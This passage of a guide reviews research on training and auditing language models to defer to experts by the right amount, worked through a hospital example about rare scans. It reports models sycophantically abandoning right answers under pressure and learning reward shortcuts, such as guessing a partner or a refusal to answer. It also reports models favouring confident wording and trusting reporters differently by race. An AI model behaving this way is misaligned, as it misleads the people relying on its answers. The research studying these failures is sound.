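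Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models both to accept persuasion and to resist it. They had two small language models debate trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the speaker produced several alternative replies, some written to persuade and others to accept or resist persuasion. Each reply earned a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer later in the debates that branched from it. The researchers then paired replies to the same message and trained a model to prefer the one with more points. They used as many pairs in which accepting was the better choice as pairs in which resisting was.

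The test set was also balanced. Half of its questions tried to talk the model out of a right answer, and half offered the right answer to a model that had started with a wrong one. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
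| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist didn't even help this model keep its right answers, partly because in some runs it learned to refuse to answer. When someone merely asked whether the model was sure, the untrained model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40%, while the balanced model's stayed at 73%.

However, the balanced model was learning to judge the answers rather than whom to believe. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of a smaller trained model's decisions to switch or stay, almost entirely from how probable that model found each of the two answers. How confident the other speaker sounded did not significantly improve the predictions. Judging by plausibility is sensible for trivia, where a model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce. It would fail on the rare scans, because there the specialist is a better judge than the model of which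 answers are plausible.

The later paper *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with balanced training. It trained four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to resist unsupported objections, to accept a reference note containing evidence, or to do both. On a fact-checking task, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist made it give way 33 percentage points less often, but also made it use the note to correct a mistake 54 points less often. Training on both goals still failed to improve them together in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

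One reason may be that giving way to pressure and using evidence depend on some of the same parts of the network. Ma and colleagues found considerable overlap between the parts most involved in each. The in-context updating study switched off a small set of weights that supported sycophancy and found that the models also became less responsive to reliable sources. Neither result rules out training a model to resist pressure and still use evidence, but a developer should measure both after every change.

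### Epistemic Context Learning

Training on track records is closer to what the hospital needs. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model its partners' answers to five past questions along with their answers to a new one. The first experiments used two AI agents as partners, one always right and the other always wrong, so a model that used the record could have answered every new question correctly by copying the reliable partner.

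Zhou and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only for a correct final answer. Qwen 2.5 3B, a three-billion-parameter model, scored 73.0% on mathematics problems when it could see its partners' answers but not their reasoning. Two tests then showed what the model had learned.

In one test, the researchers swapped the partners on the new question, so that the one with the perfect record was wrong and the other was right. The model's accuracy should have fallen sharply if it had been relying on the record, but it fell only to 62.2%. Across eight combinations of model, task and information, the swap changed accuracy by −10.8 to +8.2 points. The percentages are consistent with a mathematics test of 37 problems, on which 10.8 points is four problems, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

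In the other test, both partners were wrong on the new question. Qwen's accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4%, although the same model scored 64.9% after training without partners. It was abandoning answers it could have worked out itself. The model had learned to pick one of the partners' answers, with little regard for who gave it or whether it was right.

Other attempts at reinforcement learning among partners have had similar trouble. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025), most models trained this way still lost accuracy when they answered among simulated peers. One model's accuracy fell from 66% to 47%.

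Epistemic Context Learning splits the task into two stages:

1. The model reads only the past questions and the partners' answers to them. It writes a summary and names the most trustworthy partner. It earns a reward if it names the right one.
2. The model sees its summary in place of the full history, together with the new question and the partners' new answers. It earns a separate reward if its own final answer is right.

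Hiding the new question during the first stage is essential. When Zhou and colleagues added the reward for naming the reliable partner to ordinary one-stage training, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%. The model had learned to guess the reliable partner from the new answers without using the record.

This is how the two-stage method compared with ordinary training for Qwen 2.5 3B:

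| Training | Mathematics, answers only | Mathematics, with partners' reasoning | Programming, answers only | Programming, with partners' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Two stages, reward for the final answer only | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two stages, separate rewards | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

Later tests used four partners and harder questions, 90 from MMLU-Pro and 40 from GPQA. With three deceptive partners and one that was always right, Qwen 3 4B scored 70.0% on MMLU-Pro and 47.5% on GPQA when it saw only the partners' current answers. With the full method, it scored 82.2% and 67.5%. Much of this gain came from the two stages rather than the training, since the same model with two-stage prompts and no training scored 84.4% and 62.5%. Training mattered more for Qwen 3 8B, which rose from 70.0% to 83.3% on MMLU-Pro and from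 35.0% to 50.0% on GPQA.

The model also had to grade the past answers itself, since the example history in the paper contains no answer key. On MMLU-Pro, the trained Qwen 3 4B named the reliable partner 97% of the time. On the harder GPQA questions, it did so only 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A model can't easily tell who outperforms it by looking at questions it can't answer. The hospital's record avoids this problem because biopsies supply the right answers.

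Naming one partner is also a crude way to describe a record, because it doesn't show whether that partner is right 94% of the time or 60%, or whether the model is better than all the partners. Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers prompted to name a partner but did not train, fell from 97.8% to 66.7% on MMLU-Pro when they made the partner with the good record give wrong answers. It was using the record, but relying heavily on one partner. All the partners were AI agents, and the reliable one was either perfect or far stronger than the rest. It is untested whether the method would teach a model to recognise a person who gets 47 cases right when the model gets 44.

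### Training a model to hand over a case

Some researchers train the decision to hand over a case instead of the judgment about it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, used records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. A model predicted the decision and then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. If a wrong action costs R times as much as a person's time, and the model is right with probability p, it should pass the case on when

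R × (1 − p) > 1

With R = 4, it should do so when p is below 75%. Without training, models differed widely. Some tended to act even when they were right little more than half the time, and others passed on most cases even when they were right 90% of the time. These differences didn't follow from the models' size or design.

The researchers wrote training examples in which the reply takes the model's accuracy from the prompt, calculates the error rate, multiplies it by R and compares the result with 1. Before training, Qwen3.5 9B made the best choice 62.0% of the time at R = 4. Asking it to reason at length and stating the costs raised this to 78.8%. After supervised fine-tuning on these examples, it made the best choice almost every time, at several values of R and on film recommendations, which were not in the training data.

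The model learned a short calculation from a number in the prompt. Without that number, it made one up, and its accuracy fell to about 84%. Fine-tuning on this arithmetic doesn't teach a model that reads scans to find the right number, which is the harder task.

The rule also treats the person's answer as correct by definition. That makes sense when the question is what this person would decide, but the specialist can misread a scan. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, takes the helper's accuracy into account. Once the model has finished its own answer, his rule is the same as in learning to defer. If each reading by the specialist counts as a fiftieth of a mistake, as before, the model hands over scans when it is less than 92% sure, rather than less than 98% as under the first rule. A model trained on the first rule would therefore send the specialist scans that it reads correctly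 97% of the time, which would lower accuracy on those scans by three points and waste the specialist's time. Shaikh, whose helper was a larger language model, also argues that calibrating the model's confidence matters more than refining the rule.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that learns from experience to estimate the chance that help would improve the answer. That chance can be low even when the model is unsure, for example when a scan is so blurred that a specialist finds it just as hard to read. The system sits outside the language model, so the model needs no retraining. It can learn only from cases where it asked for help, so it asks at random in a small share of the cases where it predicts no benefit. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the system asked for help much less often than the model did when left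 to decide, and it missed useful help about as often or less often.

### A proposed training set

None of these methods trains a model to read a person's scored record and adjust its own answer towards theirs by the right amount. The following design is an untested proposal for doing so.

Each training example would contain a case with a known outcome, a person's scored record, the kind of case the record covers, and the person's answer to the new case. The designer can simulate the people, because the hospital's fifty scans are far too few, and would vary four things:

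- **Length of the record:** no cases, or 5, 20, 50 or 200.
- **Domain match:** the same kind of case, a similar kind or an unrelated one.
- **The person's accuracy:** from guessing to nearly perfect, drawn separately for each unrelated domain.
- **Truth of the new answer:** right or wrong, in every combination with the other three.

The first three should be independent of each other. The designer should then draw the new answer at random, with the person's accuracy on that kind of case as the probability that it is right. A person who is right 90% of the time will be wrong on about one new case in ten, so the model will see good records followed by mistakes as often as it should. If answers were right half the time whatever the person's accuracy, records would not help predict which answers were right, and the model would correctly learn to ignore them.

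Suppose the model puts the probability of disease at 80% and a radiologist calls the scan clear. If the designer draws radiologists' accuracies from the earlier distribution with an average of 85%, and errors are independent, the model should answer as follows:

| The radiologist's record | Estimated accuracy on rare scans | Final probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 47 of 50 rare scans | 91.4% | 27% |
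| 5 of 5 rare scans | 88.0% | 35% |
| None, or only on an unrelated task | 85.0% | 41% |
| 40 of 50 rare scans | 81.4% | 48% |

Training could borrow the two stages of Epistemic Context Learning, with two changes. The first stage would include an answer key and a description of the new kind of case, so that the model can judge whether the record applies. The model would also estimate the person's accuracy instead of naming somebody. The designer knows the accuracy that generated the record and can penalise the squared error of the estimate. For a person with 47 right answers in 50, the estimate with the smallest average penalty over many examples is 91.4%, not the raw 94%. The model could therefore learn to allow for luck without being given the formula.

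In the second stage, the model would be given the case, its own estimate and the person's answer, and would output a probability. A suitable reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, which rewards both accuracy and calibration. In the first row of the table, a model that answers 27% has an average loss of 0.59. The loss is 0.74 if it adopts the radiologist's judgment and answers 8.6%, and 1.23 if it stays at 80%. A reward based only on correct yes-or-no answers would score 27% and 8.6% the same, since both count as "no".

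A model trained this way could still learn shortcuts. If most of the simulated people are right, it can score well by accepting every answer they give. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) guards against the opposite shortcut, always disagreeing, by asking each training question twice, once with a user who believes the right answer and once with one who believes a wrong answer. Here, the designer could choose cases where the model is about as accurate as the average simulated person, so that each is right in about half of their disagreements.

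The model might also count right answers instead of calculating their share, and so prefer 120 out of 200 to 47 out of 50. Varying the length and accuracy of records independently makes this strategy fail. If every radiologist in the training set beats every student, the model might learn to follow titles, so the two groups' accuracies should overlap. It might learn to follow anyone above 90% without comparing them with itself, unless its own accuracy also varies from one kind of case to another. And it might match domains by keywords, accepting a record of reading scans for a rare disease as proof of skill at treating it, so the training set needs examples where the record is from a related domain but not the right one.

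Well-known public questions allow another shortcut. The model may recognise the right answer without using the record, much as the model trained on trivia debates relied on plausibility. The designer should include new questions that are hard for the model, and write right and wrong answers in the same style so that the model can't tell them apart by their wording. The reward should depend only on the final answer. If it depended on improvement over the first answer, the model could increase its reward by making its first answer worse.

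Simulated people make mistakes at random, whereas a real specialist and the model may both misread the same blurred scans. Some of the simulated people should therefore make mistakes on cases that are hard for the model, and the designer should add real readers' answers wherever scored ones exist. The hospital's own fifty scans should stay out of the training set because the hospital will need them to check the trained model.

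## Auditing deference

Suppose the hospital now has a model that takes the specialist's track record into account on rare scans. Before relying on it, the hospital should test whether the specialist's readings add information the model lacks, whether the model defers on the right scans, and whether the arrangement keeps working in daily use. Each question needs its own test, because the model can still defer on the wrong scans even when the specialist has useful information to add.

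### Whether the expert knows something extra

An expert can have useful information and still be less accurate than an algorithm. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describe an outcome that depends on two things. The expert sees both but judges each crudely, while the algorithm sees only one and uses it precisely. The algorithm may well make fewer mistakes, although the expert has information that no algorithm with those inputs could have. Comparing accuracy would miss this, so their test looks for the extra information directly:

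1. Pair up cases that look the same to the algorithm.
2. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the expert's two answers.
3. Count the expert's mistakes in the real data and in the swapped data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the share of swapped versions with fewer mistakes than the real answers, counting ties as half.

If the expert had used only the algorithm's inputs, the two cases in a pair would have looked the same to them, and swapping their answers would have made no difference on average. If the real answers beat nearly all the swapped versions, the expert must have had some other way of telling the cases apart.

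Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which hospitals calculate from nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse. Admission counted as right if the patient later needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Discharge counted as right if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within 30 days.

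| Who or what decides | Patients admitted | Right decisions | Serious cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors were less accurate than a simple cutoff that caught almost as many serious cases, but they knew something the score left out. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical scores on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have added mistakes in 42 pairs and removed them in two (p < 0.001). In the other pairs, a swap would have changed nothing because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. The doctors may, for example, have asked about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score.

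This result is about the doctors as a group and doesn't identify any one of them as an expert. The test also doesn't account for the possibility that a decision affects the outcome, for example if patients get urgent treatment partly because they are already in hospital. This is less of a problem at these hospitals because a different specialist usually decided on that treatment.

No two scans are identical, but Alur and colleagues point out that one can also pair cases by the algorithm's prediction. The hospital would pair rare scans that the model read the same way and with similar confidence. The true answers in such a pair differ only if the model misread exactly one of them. The model misread six of the fifty scans, and the specialist read five of those six correctly, so at most five pairs can count in the specialist's favour. If all five did and none counted against the specialist,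 the p-value would be about 0.02.

That would be much stronger than the p-value of 0.45 for the specialist being the better reader, because it supports a weaker claim.

### Whether that knowledge changes a decision

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that audits like this one measure the wrong thing. A specialist's answer may improve the estimate of whether a patient has a disease, but it is useful only if it could change what the hospital does.

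The earlier assumptions about the scans, with the model 88% sure of every reading, illustrate this:

| Model's reading | Probability of disease from the model alone | If the specialist says "disease" | If the specialist says "clear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 88% | 99.1% | 32% |
| Clear | 12% | 68% | 0.9% |

If a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of disease is above 50%, the specialist changes the decision every time they disagree with the model. If the threshold is 10%, the model alone would send everyone for a biopsy, because even a scan it reads as clear leaves a 12% chance of disease. The specialist then changes the decision only by agreeing that a scan is clear. If the threshold is 0.5%, every patient gets a biopsy whatever the specialist says, so the specialist's reading has no value for this decision, even though it is just as accurate.

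Shah and colleagues define boundary regret as the loss from sticking with the action that looked best on the model's probability alone, once the expert's answer is known. They prove that its average over the expert's possible answers equals the value of consulting the expert.

At the 10% threshold, finding one case of the disease is worth nine needless biopsies. Of 100 patients whose scans the model classifies as clear, 88 are healthy, and the specialist would spare about 83 of them a biopsy. The specialist would also miss the disease in 0.7 patients, a loss equivalent to about 6.5 needless biopsies. Consulting the specialist is therefore worth about 76 needless biopsies per 100 scans that the model classifies as clear, and nothing on scans that it classifies as diseased.

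Shah and colleagues tested the measure on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each checked for five conditions. An image classifier made the first judgment. The researchers compared ways of choosing a tenth of the images for a radiologist to review. One method chose the images with the highest expected boundary regret, another chose those where the radiologist's answer was likely to be most informative, and a third chose at random.

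| Relative cost of mistakes | Strongest disagreements that changed no decision | Gain per 100 images: boundary regret | Gain: most informative | Gain: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally bad | 11.2% | 8.8 | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Missed condition five times worse | 28.3% | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| False alarm five times worse | 97.4% | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

In the first row, the gain is the number of additional right answers. The "strongest disagreements" are the 10% of images on which the radiologist and the classifier differed most. When false alarms were very costly, almost none of those disagreements would have changed what anyone did.

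Reviewing the images closest to the decision threshold gained 7.4 in the first row. It did nearly as well as boundary regret in the second row and equally well in the third. A hospital that knows its costs but has little data on its experts could start with this simpler method.

The gains would probably be smaller with a good model. Reviewing ten random images produced about four more right answers, so this classifier must have made many mistakes. The researchers also took the majority vote of the other four radiologists as the truth, which favours anyone who reads images like a radiologist. Neither problem affects the proof, but the method needs well-calibrated probabilities. In one simulation, shifting the model's log-odds by 1 caused false findings of a benefit in about half of the cases where there was none.

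The two audits are compatible. Alur and colleagues describe extra information as necessary for complementarity but don't claim it is sufficient. If their test finds none in a large enough record, the hospital has little reason to consult the specialist. If it finds some, the hospital can use boundary regret to decide which scans the specialist should read.

### Whether the model changes the right answers

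A model that hears from the specialist can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, work out when the corrections outweigh the damage. Let a be the share of the model's first answers that are right, b the share of its wrong answers that it changes, and h the share of its right answers that it changes. On a yes-or-no question, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so

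change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

Accuracy rises only if the first term is larger than the second, which means that

b / h > a / (1 − a)

The left side is the model's selectivity of revision, which is how many times as likely it is to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 88% accuracy, the right side is 0.88/0.12, or 7.3. On the fifty scans, the model starts with 44 right answers and six wrong ones. If it changes four right answers to wrong ones, it has to correct at least five of the six wrong ones to end up with more right answers than it started with. Across all scans, where its accuracy is 95%, it would have to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one to improve.

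The model would easily pass this test if it always adopted the specialist's answer. It would change five of its six wrong answers (83%) and two of its 44 right ones (4.5%), a ratio of about 18 between the two rates.

Tang and Lin tested language models on 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and contracts, each with a text excerpt meant to settle it. The model first answered the question, then saw the question, excerpt and its answer again and reconsidered under one of three conditions. In the first, nobody disagreed. In the second, an anonymous assistant had given the opposite answer without reasons. The third was the same as the second, except that the assistant was described as "specialized" in the field.

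These are the results when the disagreeing assistant was a specialist:

| Model | First answers right | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
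| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |

All five models lost accuracy, even though they changed wrong answers more readily than right ones. Mistral and Claude Sonnet 4 changed fairly similar numbers of answers, 358 and 471, but Sonnet lost more than eight times as much accuracy. How often a model gives way is therefore a poor measure of how much accuracy it loses.

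Tang and Lin also tested four newer models on 250 questions with somewhat different prompts. GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.8 points, Grok 4.5 lost 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost 2.7. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.4 and was the only model above its break-even ratio, with a ratio of 11.0 against the 8.3 it needed to break even. But it changed only seven answers, four for the better and three for the worse. One more change for the worse would have erased the gain, so the result mainly shows that Opus rarely gave way.

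The assistant always contradicted the model's first answer, so it was right only when the model was wrong, which was 10–17% of the time. The specialist is right in five of the seven disagreements on rare scans. A model could therefore do badly in this test and still gain from listening to the specialist. The hospital should run the same two passes with the specialist's real answers.

Calling the assistant a specialist had mixed effects. Compared with anonymous disagreement, it made GPT-4o mini change its answer 6.9 points more often and lowered its accuracy by 5.2 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed its answer 1.9 points less often and became 2.4 points more accurate.

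A stated track record usually made little difference. Tang and Lin tested five models on 500 questions each (250 for the two newest), adding that the specialized assistant had answered similar questions correctly in the past. Models then changed their answers 0.8 to 4.4 percentage points more often, a statistically significant increase for two of the five. The added sentence gave no numbers, so a detailed record might have more influence. But adding that the expert "may be wrong", which is true of every expert, cut Claude Sonnet 4's changes from 7.8% to 1.4%. The models seem to have responded to the description's tone as well as its content.

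In one test, telling three models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change cut the number of right answers changed to wrong ones from 171 to 76, without reducing corrections. The instruction worked less well when the disagreeing assistant gave an argument. It would also be wrong for rare scans, because the specialist is useful there precisely when the model can't see in the image why its answer should change.

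### What to record in use

Tests before installation can't show whether deference keeps working, so the hospital needs a log. For every rare scan, it should record:

| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The kind of case, and who or what classified it | Catches deference on common scans |
| The model's version, and the information each reader had | Shows when an old record no longer applies |
| Each reader's answer and confidence before seeing the other's | Keeps both track records separate |
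| The specialist's record as the model saw it | Shows how much weight the answer deserved |
| The model's answer after seeing the specialist's | Gives its selectivity of revision |
| Who made the decision, and what the hospital did | Separates changes of belief from handovers |
| The outcome, its source and its date, or "unknown" | Allows scoring without counting missing outcomes as successes |

A model's answer can change after it sees an expert's, so a log that holds only the later answer can make deference look like independent agreement. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 configurations of eight models, with and without a clinician's reasoning. Although they told the models to do their own analysis, the share of responses that had at least three possible diagnoses in common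 with the clinician's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5% when the models had seen that list.

In that study, an expert's reasoning made models list the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often on average, though some of them may have just copied it from the expert's list. Reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis made them list it 5.4 points less often. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

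Lopez and colleagues also found a reason to record the specialist's confidence. When three models received a signal that the clinician was uncertain, they regained the accuracy they had lost to bad advice and kept the benefit of good advice.

The log should record who actually made the decision, because a person can be part of the process without correcting anything. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites earlier work in which human monitors were less likely to step in when an algorithm's recommendations were least accurate.

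If the hospital always follows the specialist, it may never find out what would have happened if it had followed the model. It could instead follow the model in a small, randomly chosen share of disagreements. This is acceptable only where both options are safe, such as repeating a scan after three months or after four. If the alternative is to skip a biopsy that one reader thinks necessary, the hospital should do the biopsy and record the result. The log should also include each case's chance of being chosen. If that chance was one in ten, the case represents ten similar cases in the analysis.

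### Checks for status, style and identity

The hospital can also run checks that don't involve patients. It gives a copy of the model an old scan and the specialist's answer, then changes one thing about the specialist and compares the results. The admissions study uses the same kind of comparison to measure whether a different algorithm score changes the decision about the same applicant, which doesn't require knowing who was right.

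To check whether status affects the model's deference, the hospital runs the test proposed earlier, showing the model the same scored record under different titles. The model's accuracy estimates for a radiologist and for someone with no medical title should differ by only 4.3 points. Tang and Lin's cleanest experiment suggests that titles need checking even when the expert gives reasons. Three models changed their answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often when a two-sentence argument came from a specialist than when the same argument came from an anonymous assistant. For four newer models, the average difference was 2.0 points.

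**Confident wording.** An audit can make the specialist's wording more assertive or more hesitant while keeping the answer and stated probability the same. In *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote 504 research papers in both styles without changing their scientific content, and six language models reviewed them. Each reviewer gave the confident version the higher score 1.3 to 7.0 times as often as the hesitant one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted the confident version but not the hesitant one for 21.0% of the papers, and the reverse for 2.8%.

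Much of this was probably a penalty for hesitation. The hesitant versions had about nine times as many hedging words as the originals and scored below them with all six models. The confident versions scored significantly above the originals with only two of the six. An AI could therefore give too little weight to a careful specialist who writes "possibly" and "appears to".

**Fluent English.** The same researchers also rewrote the papers with features typical of native or non-native writers, and found no significant difference in scores in their main test. However, *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that 34 open models gave slightly worse answers to less fluent prompts. Each extra point on a four-point fluency scale went with a gain of 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point quality scale. That study measured the quality of the help people received, not how much the models believed them, so the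 hospital should test both.

Statistics can make a record look rigorous even when they are impossible. If someone reads 47 of 50 scans correctly, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 84% to 98%, so a note giving the range as 93.9% to 94.1% must be wrong. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) put errors like this into workplace discussions where several sources disagreed. Adding valid statistics to a source's description of its method increased its influence on six models, and adding impossible ones increased it about 74% as much. When asked for a statistical review of such an interval on its own, the models nearly always identified the flaw.

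Instructions to check the numbers didn't make the models better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. The models that became more sceptical of impossible statistics also trusted valid ones less. The hospital should therefore use ordinary software to calculate the record and its range, so that the model doesn't have to judge someone's account of them.

In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had models judge how far to trust a person who reported the colour of a chip drawn from an urn, changing only the description of the person. GPT-5.6 Luna, at its high reasoning setting, treated the report as worthless in 46% of sessions when the person was Black and in 9% when the person was white. When it did assess the person, it trusted Black reporters slightly more (0.85 compared with 0.81).

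An audit of average trust can miss this. Luna set aside a Black male professor's report in 27% of sessions and a white male professor's in 10%, yet its average trust in both was 0.77. The hospital should therefore measure separately how often the model ignores a report and how much weight it gives the reports it doesn't ignore. Among the other models, Claude Opus 5 never set a report aside, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so somewhat more often for white reporters.

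A model may also infer identity from the way someone writes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) measures this by the share of 102 medical questions on which a model's chance of recommending medical help differs significantly between groups of users.

Arnold and colleagues found that telling Luna to treat the description as irrelevant made matters worse, because at its low reasoning setting it then set aside 63–93% of reports from every group. It worked better to tell models after each report whether it was true. After twelve rounds, the difference in trust between Black and white reporters with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations. When Luna's trust was scored but it wasn't shown the truth, it ignored nearly everyone, so the hospital has to show the model the outcomes as well as record them. The hospital can also leave the specialist's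 name and description out of the prompt, since the model needs only the record.

### A one-page audit of the fifty scans

Suppose the hospital now runs all these tests. The figures for the first readings come from the original record, and the rest are invented to show what such an audit might look like.

| Question | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads rare scans better? | Specialist 47, model 44; the specialist is right in 5 of 7 disagreements (p = 0.45) | Probably the specialist |
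| Does the specialist know something extra? | Four matched pairs count, all in the specialist's favour (p = 0.03) | Probably |
| Can it change a decision? | With a 10% biopsy threshold, only when the model says "clear" | The specialist reads those scans first |
| Does the model change the right answers? | It changes 4 of 6 wrong answers and 1 of 44 right ones; ratio 29, needed 7.3 | Its score rises from 44 to 47 |
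| Is the joint result better than the specialist's? | 47 against 47 | No |
| Do titles matter too much? | 5 points for the same record; 4.3 expected | No clear problem |
| Does confident wording matter? | 11 points at the same stated probability; 0 expected | Send answers as fixed fields, without free text |
| Does the model ignore some groups more often? | 3% of reports for each group tested | No difference found |

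The model passes the break-even test, but that test compares it only with its first answers. The specialist alone does as well as the specialist and the model together. Until the model can improve on the specialist's score, the hospital may as well let the specialist alone decide the rare scans they read.

Even the apparent pass is uncertain. The model changed only five answers, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen by chance 38% of the time. The true share of wrong answers it changes could be as low as 22%, and the true share of right answers it changes could be as high as 12%. The ratio would then be less than two, below the required 7.3.

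Fifty scans are also too few to judge small groups, such as patients with earlier surgery, or to settle who is the better reader. Settling that would take about 300. A kind of mistake that never appeared among the fifty could still affect nearly 6% of rare scans. The record also can't show how well the specialist will read once the model has called most of their scans clear.
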